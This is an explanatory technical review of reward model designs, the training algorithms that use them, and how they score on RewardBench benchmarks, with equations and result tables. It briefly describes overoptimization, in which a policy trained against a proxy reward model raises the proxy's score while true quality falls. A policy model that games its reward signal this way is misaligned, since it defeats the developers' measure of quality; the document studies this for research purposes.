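# How reward model designs compare on benchmarks and in training

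## Four designs of reward model and three ways to test them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that evaluates a language model's responses, providing the signal developers use to train that language model. Training requires far more judgements than people can provide at an affordable price, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its output instead of collecting more. The language model being trained is called the policy. The pretrained language model from which developers build a reward model is called the reward model's backbone.

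Reward models differ in the form of their output. Some give a response a numerical score, some compare two responses, and some write a verdict in words. Which form performs best depends partly on the test.

### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training loop that most later work adapts. The OpenAI team first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs to compare, and the team trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters to predict which response in each pair the contractors had preferred.

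Reinforcement learning came last. The policy samples a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats with a new prompt. No person takes part in this stage, so the policy learns about human preferences only through the reward model, and errors in the reward model affect what it learns. To limit how far the policy drifted from its starting point, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew with the drift. They measured drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

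### Four designs

The InstructGPT reward model, as the OpenAI team's work became known, is a scalar reward model: it reads a prompt $x$ and one response $y$ and outputs one number $r(x,y)$. To build such a model, developers remove the backbone's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word, and fit a layer that outputs a single value. Papers also call the result a discriminative or classifier reward model. Its training data are usually pairs in which an annotator preferred one response, and the link between pairs and single scores comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats the chance that response $a$ beats response $b$ as a logistic function of the gap between their scores:

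$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well, so a single score means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to shift their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

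A regression reward model has the same architecture and a different target. Annotators rate each response on a fixed scale, and training minimises the squared error between the model's output and the rating $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained models of this sort at NVIDIA on five-point ratings. One version predicted five qualities (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and another predicted helpfulness alone. With this design, a score has meaning by itself, and a single rated response is a complete training example. But ratings can miss differences between responses. In 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who saw them side by side still consistently preferred one.

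A joint pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses in one pass and outputs the probability that the first is better, $P = \sigma(h(x, y_a, y_b))$, where $h$ can be any function of all three texts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies this design under "custom classifiers" and cites Jiang and colleagues (2023), who ran every pair from a pool of candidates through such a model to find the best one. Reading the responses together can in principle reveal small differences that separate readings would obscure. But unlike a model that gives each response a scalar score, a joint model can prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, and its verdict may change when the responses swap places.

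This position bias is well known in language models that act as judges. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite measurements by Zheng and colleagues (2023) that put it between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude, compared with a gap of about 5 percentage points among their own human annotators. The usual remedy is to train on both orders of every pair, and often to query both orders too.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text. Most commonly, it reads an instruction, the prompt and two responses, and outputs a label, A or B. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the training loss for the label as $-\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)$, the negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct label $l$ as its next token $w$ after the input $s$. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes an answer-only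 judge, which outputs only the label, from a thinking judge, which first writes a reasoning trace and then a label that depends on it. A pointwise judge instead reads one response at a time and writes a grade.

An answer-only judge that reads a pair works much like the joint pairwise model. Both read the two texts and then assign probabilities to two outcomes. The main difference is that the judge keeps the backbone's vocabulary layer and is given written instructions.

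The literature uses "pairwise" in two senses. It can mean that a model learned from pairs, as every scalar model with a Bradley-Terry loss does, or that a model reads two responses at once. Both senses appear in the tables of *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The tables list Skywork-Reward, a family of scalar models that score responses one at a time, as trained by "pairwise ranking", and they class PairJudge RM as pairwise because it takes in two solutions together. Below, "joint pairwise" always means that the model reads two responses at once.

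### One prompt through all four designs

Suppose a user asks for 68 °F in Celsius. Response A is curt but correct. It subtracts 32, multiplies by 5/9, and gets 20 °C. Response B is longer and friendlier, but it multiplies before subtracting and gets 5.8 °C. The table uses invented numbers to show how each design might handle the pair.

| Design | Input | Output (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | A and B in separate passes | 1.9 for A, 0.7 for B |
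| Scalar, regression on ratings from 0 to 4 | A and B in separate passes | 3.4 for A, 1.8 for B |
| Joint pairwise | A and B together | 0.88 that the first is better with A first; 0.26 with B first |
| Generative, answer-only | A and B together | the label "A" |
| Generative, thinking | A and B together | a few lines that redo the sum, then the label "A" |
| Generative, pointwise | A and B in separate passes | "9 out of 10" for A, "3 out of 10" for B |

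Every design ranks A first, so all six rows get the same mark on this item, but their outputs carry different amounts of information. The Bradley-Terry scores differ by 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% chance that an annotator prefers A and a loss of 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.46. Scores of 101.9 and 100.7 would give the same probability and loss, but they would be absurd values for the regression model. If annotators had rated the responses 4 and 1, the regression model's squared errors would be 0.36 and 0.64, and it would keep learning from this pair even though it already ranks the responses correctly.

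The joint model's two readings translate into 88% and 74% in favour of A. Changing the order of the responses therefore shifted the result by 14 points, and averaging over both orders gives 81%. The bare label A doesn't indicate how strongly A is preferred. A developer who needs that has to derive it, for instance from the probability the model assigned to the label, and some methods work much better than others.

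### How a judgement becomes an update

Three algorithms account for most of the training runs that compare reward models, and they do not all accept the same kind of input.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses one numerical reward per response. It makes a response more likely if the reward is higher than a second network, the value model, predicted, and less likely if it is lower. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that an unconstrained update would move the policy too far. To keep the new policy near the old one (hence "proximal"), the objective clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each action, which removes any gain from pushing the ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

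GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, also needs a number per response but drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, the reward model scores them all, and the algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, the quantity that sets the direction and size of the update:

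$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO converts rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 within a group into advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 100 to all four rewards, or doubling them, doesn't change the advantages. Only the relative spacing of rewards within a group therefore affects the policy, so the arbitrary zero of a Bradley-Terry model does no harm.

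After division by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 also become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference that may be pure noise changes the policy as much as a large one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for right-or-wrong rewards. A correct response has an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, but 1 if four are correct.

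GRPO's normalisation can also cancel parts of the reward that developers meant to include. Raychev and colleagues also used GRPO to train the thinking judges themselves, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus if the judge still picked the same response when the order of the two was swapped. The bonus multiplied every correct reward in a group by the same factor, so normalisation removed almost all of its effect, and they do not credit it with any of the gains.

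Online DPO (direct preference optimization) takes a verdict on a pair and needs no number. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the version by Guo and colleagues (2024): at each step the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy learns from the result. With $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the other, $\pi_{ref}$ a frozen copy of an earlier policy and $\beta$ a constant, the loss for one pair is

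$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the policy's own shift in log probability in place of a reward score. Online DPO takes new pairs from the policy during training, whereas ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set, so the online judge has to compare whatever the policy has learned to write by then.

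Scalar reward models work directly with PPO and GRPO, and pairwise judges work directly with online DPO. Every other combination needs a conversion step, so the experiment measures the effect of both the reward model and the conversion.

### Three tests

Benchmark accuracy is the easiest test to run. It is the share of test items on which the reward model ranks the response labelled as better above the other one, and random guessing scores about 50%. RewardBench, a public benchmark used in many of the studies below, has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It sorts them into Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning, and its overall score is the plain average of the four category accuracies. This kind of test works for any design, since every design can rank two responses.

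The highest score a reward model can reach depends on the labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models matched the contractors' choices 72.4% of the time, and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose labels were not used in training. An accuracy in the low seventies may therefore be close to the maximum on raw human preferences. RewardBench scores above 90% are presumably due in part to items with a clearer answer, such as a right and a wrong solution to the same mathematics problem.

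A benchmark tests reward models only on responses fixed in advance. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged policy writes $N$ responses to each prompt, and the experimenter keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The result depends on that single response, so one bad response with an inflated score can spoil it, even if the reward model ranks most pairs correctly. The selection pressure rises with $N$. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the original policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for $N = 16$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$.

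The last and most expensive test is to train a policy on the reward model's signal and measure how good the policy becomes. Only this test reproduces how reward models are actually used, because the policy changes in response to the reward model and can start producing kinds of text on which nobody has checked the reward model's scores. Benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts the outcome of this training, which is a main reason to run the other two tests as well as the benchmark.

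Both of the later tests need an independent measure of quality. People could provide it, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that human labels would cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model instead. This gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold model's score.

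As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. That falling stage is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and fitted the gold score under best-of-N sampling by

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a better reward model shows itself in a higher peak, and often in a later one. For reinforcement learning the term $\beta d$ became $\beta \log d$. Reinforcement learning also used up far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same proxy score, and for this reason a given amount of drift under one method says little about the other.

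A gold evaluator makes thousands of measurements practical, but every result then depends on that evaluator. Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which the more upvoted story counted as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues point out that people wrote those stories, so this agreement does not establish that the judge's preferences are reliable for stories written by a heavily trained policy.

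### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison shows that one design is better than another only if both use the same preference data, backbone, reward model size, training method, and inference budget (the computation the reward model uses for each judgement). There is evidence that each of these affects the result.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-evaluator experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scalar proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue, from theory and from the fit, that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence allowed. Under this law, ten times as much data increases the gain by about a tenth at the upper end of their range, and raising $K$ far beyond $\log M$ risks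 overoptimization. Two designs trained on datasets of different sizes would therefore have different maximum gains, and training against them should stop at different points.

Regression and Bradley-Terry reward models are hard to compare because regression needs ratings and Bradley-Terry needs choices between responses. Developers can turn ratings into choices by comparing the numbers, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that such converted data trained Bradley-Terry models poorly. They say a matched comparison requires the same prompts and responses, annotated separately for each purpose, at a quality high enough for differences to show. To their knowledge, no public dataset met these requirements before they released theirs in October 2024.

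Size and backbone are easier to control, but leaderboards rarely control them because each entry has its own. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the coefficients of the overoptimization curve changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried several starting models for their reward models and got better results from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the base Llama-3.1-70B or the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4.

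The training method can matter more than any of these. Raychev and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter thinking judge in three ways, using the same dataset. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training, 60.7% after STaR (a method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning), 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO. Testing only imitation would have greatly understated how accurate the judge could become.

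This factor is also the hardest to hold fixed, because some training methods suit particular designs. Supervised fine-tuning suits an answer-only judge because the correct output is a known label. A thinking judge has no reference text for its reasoning unless someone supplies one, and GRPO avoids the need for one by rewarding only the verdict. Raychev and colleagues trained their answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning and their thinking judges with GRPO. They state that they compare two practical pipelines and do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

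Comparisons also tend not to match inference budgets, for a similar reason. A scalar model scores eight responses in eight short forward passes. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, and a thinking judge writes a passage of reasoning for each. Researchers could give the scalar model an equal budget by using a larger backbone or averaging several models, but they rarely do.

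Even careful studies therefore leave some differences uncontrolled. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference dataset with the same backbone, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is a closer match than most comparisons offer. But the dataset also contained written human rationales, which the generative model could learn from and a Bradley-Terry loss cannot use.

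## Public benchmarks: which designs lead, and on what

Leaderboards rank far more reward models than any controlled experiment has compared. The best-known leaderboards come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that released RewardBench in March 2024 and RewardBench 2 in June 2025. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters leads the 2025 RewardBench 2 table, ahead of much larger language models acting as judges, though some of those judges beat it on mathematics or factual accuracy.

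### The first RewardBench

Ai2's paper *RewardBench* (2024) presented its benchmark as the first for reward models. In part of the test set, one response is worse because of a bug or a false statement, a difference *RewardBench* calls "subtle, but verifiable".

Strong models soon scored so close together near the top that they became hard to tell apart. The scalar models listed in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) score between 90.2 and 95.0. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives scores by category for both scalar and generative models, and in its results, training a model to judge matters more than its output format. A 70-billion-parameter judge trained for the task scored 92.7, and the scalar Skywork-Reward 8B scored 93.1. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, general-purpose models prompted to judge, scored 86.7 and 86.8. Every specially trained model,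 scalar or generative, outscored both in the Reasoning category.

### How RewardBench 2 is built

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to have harder items and scores that predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

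| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Code, then people |
| Math | 183 | Correct answer | Majority vote over sampled answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | GPT-4o with a rubric, then people |
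| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual question, not a slightly altered one | People checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | People |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Choosing among four candidates is harder than choosing between two, even when the material is the same. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested both formats by splitting the items, excluding Ties, into pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, the leading scalar model, was right on 95.0% of pairs but ranked the right response above all three wrong ones on only 87.6% of items.

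Ties works differently from the other domains. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. Half of the test is accuracy, meaning that every right answer has to score above every wrong one. The other half is margins, meaning that the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. If a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 1.5, "brown" 1.2 and "grey" 1.0, the order is correct, but the model fails on margins because red is 3.5 points above green and green is only 0.3 above brown. Scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.3 would pass both parts. Malik and colleagues included the margin because a policy trained on the first set of scores would learn to say "red" much more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown".

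### How judges took the test

Unlike scalar models, generative judges need special arrangements for this, so Malik and colleagues ran each judge in two ways. In one, the judge saw the prompt with all four responses and picked the best. In the other, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10. If the right response tied for the highest rating, the judge received partial credit of a half for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. They reported the better of each judge's two scores.

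This procedure raises a judge's score slightly by taking the better of two results. But it also reduces a judge's credit for giving several responses the same rating, which the judges often did. The exception is the Ties domain, where identical ratings for all the right answers are ideal. Malik and colleagues add that the providers' content filters may have interfered with some Safety requests.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped filter the Factuality items, and an item stayed in only if Claude and GPT-4o chose the same response as the most accurate. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3 on Factuality as a judge. The most likely explanation is that choosing the most accurate response is a different task from choosing or rating the best one.

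The RewardBench 2 leaderboard includes almost no joint pairwise models, so it compares scalar models with generative ones. *CE-RM* (2026), which presents a small pointwise judge, leaves the pairwise models' RewardBench 2 results blank on the grounds that the benchmark is incompatible with them by design. A pairwise model could pick a winner among the four responses through a knockout, but its verdicts provide no scores for computing the margins in the Ties subset.

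Nandakishore also presented the candidates in two different orders. The order changed the decision on 21.9% of items for Qwen3-8B, a generative judge, and on 0.2% for the scalar Skywork model.

### Scores by design and domain

The table gives six of the 21 entries that Malik and colleagues list as the best.

| Model | Design | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
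|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
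| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

LMUnit, from the company Contextual AI, evaluates responses with unit tests written in plain language. Malik and colleagues classify it as a language-model judge, while *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the discriminative models.

On Math, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the best scalar model by 12 points, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (85.2) beats it by almost 8. Being able to work out a problem helps a model mark the answers. But generative judges in general do not share Gemini's lead, since Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both versions of LMUnit all score below Skywork-Reward-V2 8B on Math.

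Scalar models do best on Safety and Focus. On Safety, every scalar model from outside Ai2 scores above 91.3, the highest score of any judge. On Focus, most scalar models score above 91, while the four general-purpose judges score between 80.5 and 92.1. LMUnit matches the scalar models on Focus, so generating text does not by itself prevent a model from detecting an off-topic response.

Precise instruction following is hard for both designs. Of the models listed, only Skywork-Reward-V2 8B and the two Gemini models score above 54.4.

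### Results from 2026

All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the ranking was already unstable that year. The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) placed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the leaders at the benchmark's launch in June, but Malik and colleagues' later table ranks it seventh. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, an undated database entry, covers 188 systems and describes the benchmark as not yet saturated.

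In June 2026, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba compared newer systems. Qwen3.5-27B, an open general-purpose model prompted to judge, scored 81.1, which is 16 points above GPT-4o and higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the year before. Their own system, Skill-RM, gives the same model a folder of rubrics, checklists and tools to open as needed, and scored 85.0. This generative system scored 0.9 points higher than Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, but that lead is too small to mean much, because a rough calculation from the size of the domains puts the sampling error of a single average at about one point. Skill-RM also needs much more computation per judgement than a scalar model.

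The folder helped only because the judge could choose what to read from it. When Chen and colleagues pasted the same material directly into the prompt, the score fell from 81.1 to 77.7.

Reasoning judges trained specifically as reward models did worse. Chen and colleagues reran two with 32 billion parameters, RM-R1 and RRM, which scored 71.0 and 70.1. Both use older backbones than Qwen3.5, which may explain their lower scores more than any harm from the training.

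Nandakishore's October 2026 rerun covers 70% of the prompts, leaves out Ties and gives each prompt equal weight, so its numbers are not on the same scale as the leaderboard's. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scored 87.6, while the two judges, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored 73.2 and 67.5. Weighting Malik and colleagues' figures for the Skywork model the same way gives about 89, so the rerun roughly reproduces their result. The scalar model's lead of more than 14 points is much wider than in Chen and colleagues' table, but Nandakishore limited both judges to 64 tokens of output, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

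Two other studies found similar patterns. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models on six benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Scalar models led at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tested models on long responses, found that scalar classifiers took most of the top places but generative models led on the reasoning subset.

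### Why a leaderboard cannot isolate the design

In the 2025 table, the best scalar model and the best judge differ by 2.0 points. Scalar models often differ from one another by more than that, as Malik and colleagues found when they trained 120 of them with the Bradley-Terry loss and varied the data, backbone and training settings.

The backbone model had the largest effect on the average score. With the same preference data, a reward model built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama added 3.3 points. The backbone also affects how well a reward model does in particular domains. On Math, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 71.6, while the one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.9.

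Training data changed scores on individual categories more than it changed the average. Malik and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, one from Ai2's Tulu project and one from the Skywork team. The model scored 76.2 on Focus and 75.4 on Factuality with the Tulu data, and 92.3 and 62.5 with the Skywork data. The 16-point difference on Focus comes entirely from the data, and it is almost as large as the 18-point gap between Skywork-Reward-V2 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scalar models' lead on Focus may therefore be due more to the datasets their developers favour than to the use of scalar scores.

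The Skywork models show the same thing outside Ai2's experiments. The first and second generations both include a scalar model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the first scores 73.1 and the second 84.1.

Malik and colleagues suspect that outside developers tuned their models to do well on the first RewardBench, which they call "metric capture". Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were almost perfectly correlated for Malik and colleagues' own models (0.97 across the 17 they used for reinforcement learning), but less closely correlated for outside models. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fits this suspicion well. It scored 95.0 on RewardBench, the best of the scalar models in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, but 72.5 on RewardBench 2. One of Malik and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models scored 88.9 and 72.6, so LDL-Reward's six-point lead on the first benchmark disappeared on the second.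 This is only one case, and LDL-Reward may simply be better at the kinds of item that only the first benchmark contains.

### Ranking reward models by their disagreements

Another response to stale test sets is to create new items wherever reward models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, after rewriting them to be more complex, and had five language models answer each one. Ten reward models scored all 5,000 responses. Because reward models use different scales, Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models $A$ and $B$ and two responses to the same prompt, the disagreement is

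$$D = \big|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\big|$$

If $A$ gives the responses 0.9 and 0.3 while $B$ gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then $D$ is 0.8. Luo and colleagues kept the ten response pairs with the highest $D$ for each of the 45 pairings of reward models. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked the better response in each of these 450 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins and losses into a ranking.

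Seven of the ten reward models also appear in Malik and colleagues' table, which makes it possible to compare the two rankings directly.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Place among the ten | Agreement with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 10 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 7 | 37.6% |
| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | 76.7 | 2 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 75.8 | 1 | 91.6% |
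| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 9 | 26.0% |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 4 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 6 | 44.1% |

Of these seven models, the best on RewardBench 2 came last on the other test. The rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.3, so a high rank on one did not predict a high rank on the other. All three second-generation Skywork models ranked lower on the other test than on RewardBench 2, and the two 27-billion-parameter models built on Gemma 2 moved up to the top two places.

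This shows that the ranking of scalar models can change sharply when the items change. We can't tell from it whether scalar or generative models generalise better, because all ten models gave each response a single score.

The agreement rates come from pairs chosen because two reward models favour different responses, so they are not accuracies. Claude normally agrees with one model and not the other, which is why the ten rates average almost exactly 50%. A model with a rate of 24.9% disagreed with Claude in most of its sharpest disagreements with the other nine, but it may still agree with Claude on the great majority of ordinary pairs.

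Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate the robustness of Skywork-Reward-V2 8B. They have some good evidence for their ranking. It stayed stable over five runs with different random samples, and it barely changed when they kept five pairs per pairing instead of 100. Three NLP researchers also judged 200 of the pairs, and their majority vote matched Claude's choice 94.5% of the time.

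However, the two tests may also favor different answers. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a Skywork model chose the shorter answer and Claude the more comprehensive one. They list a preference for short answers among the recurrent failures. The same preference helps on the public benchmarks, where Nandakishore found that always choosing the longer response scores 44.1% on RewardBench and 41.8% on RewardBench 2 pairs, both below chance. When the shorter response was correct, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B chose the longer one only 8.2% of the time. A model that has learned to prefer shorter responses would do well on those benchmarks but badly with a judge who values depth.

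The rescaling step could also have affected the ranking. It divides each model's scores by their range, so one extreme score shrinks the gaps between the others, and the size of those gaps determines which pairs enter the competition.

Luo and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on 4,500 of these contested pairs. Its RewardBench 2 average rose from 56.8 to 59.9, with gains of 7.1 points on Ties and 4.5 on Math, but its Focus score fell by 5.4 points.

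## Same data, different training target: regression, Bradley-Terry and classification

A few studies keep the backbone and the responses fixed and change only what the scalar model learns to predict, such as a human rating or the winner of a comparison. In the most closely matched comparisons so far, the training target barely matters for reward models with 70 billion parameters. For models of up to about 10 billion parameters, the target changed RewardBench scores by 13 points on average.

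### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

The best-matched data come from HelpSteer2-Preference, which Wang and colleagues released. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better, which gives each preference a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. They could mark both responses invalid but could not call a tie.

Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those judgements lay more than two points apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 went into training. Regression models can still train on the responses in the dropped pairs, because each response has its own rating even when the two are equally good. The Bradley-Terry models therefore use only about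 two-thirds of the responses available to regression.

Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing $\Delta$ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, they are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{regular} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{margin} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{scaled} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The regular loss ignores how strong the preference was. The margin loss, which Wang and colleagues took from a 2023 paper by Touvron and colleagues, subtracts the strength $m$ from the gap, so the loss stays high until the gap exceeds $m$. The scaled loss is new and multiplies the regular loss by $m$, which amounts to showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The table gives each loss for a pair with strength 3.

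| Model's gap $\Delta$ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct, wide gap) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (correct, narrow gap) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 (badly wrong) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss on the second pair is 2.13 even though the model already ranks it correctly, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can push the model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues also expect labelling errors to affect it less, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the least weight.

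All the models in the next table use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as their backbone. The scores are RewardBench accuracies.

| Training target | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
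| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

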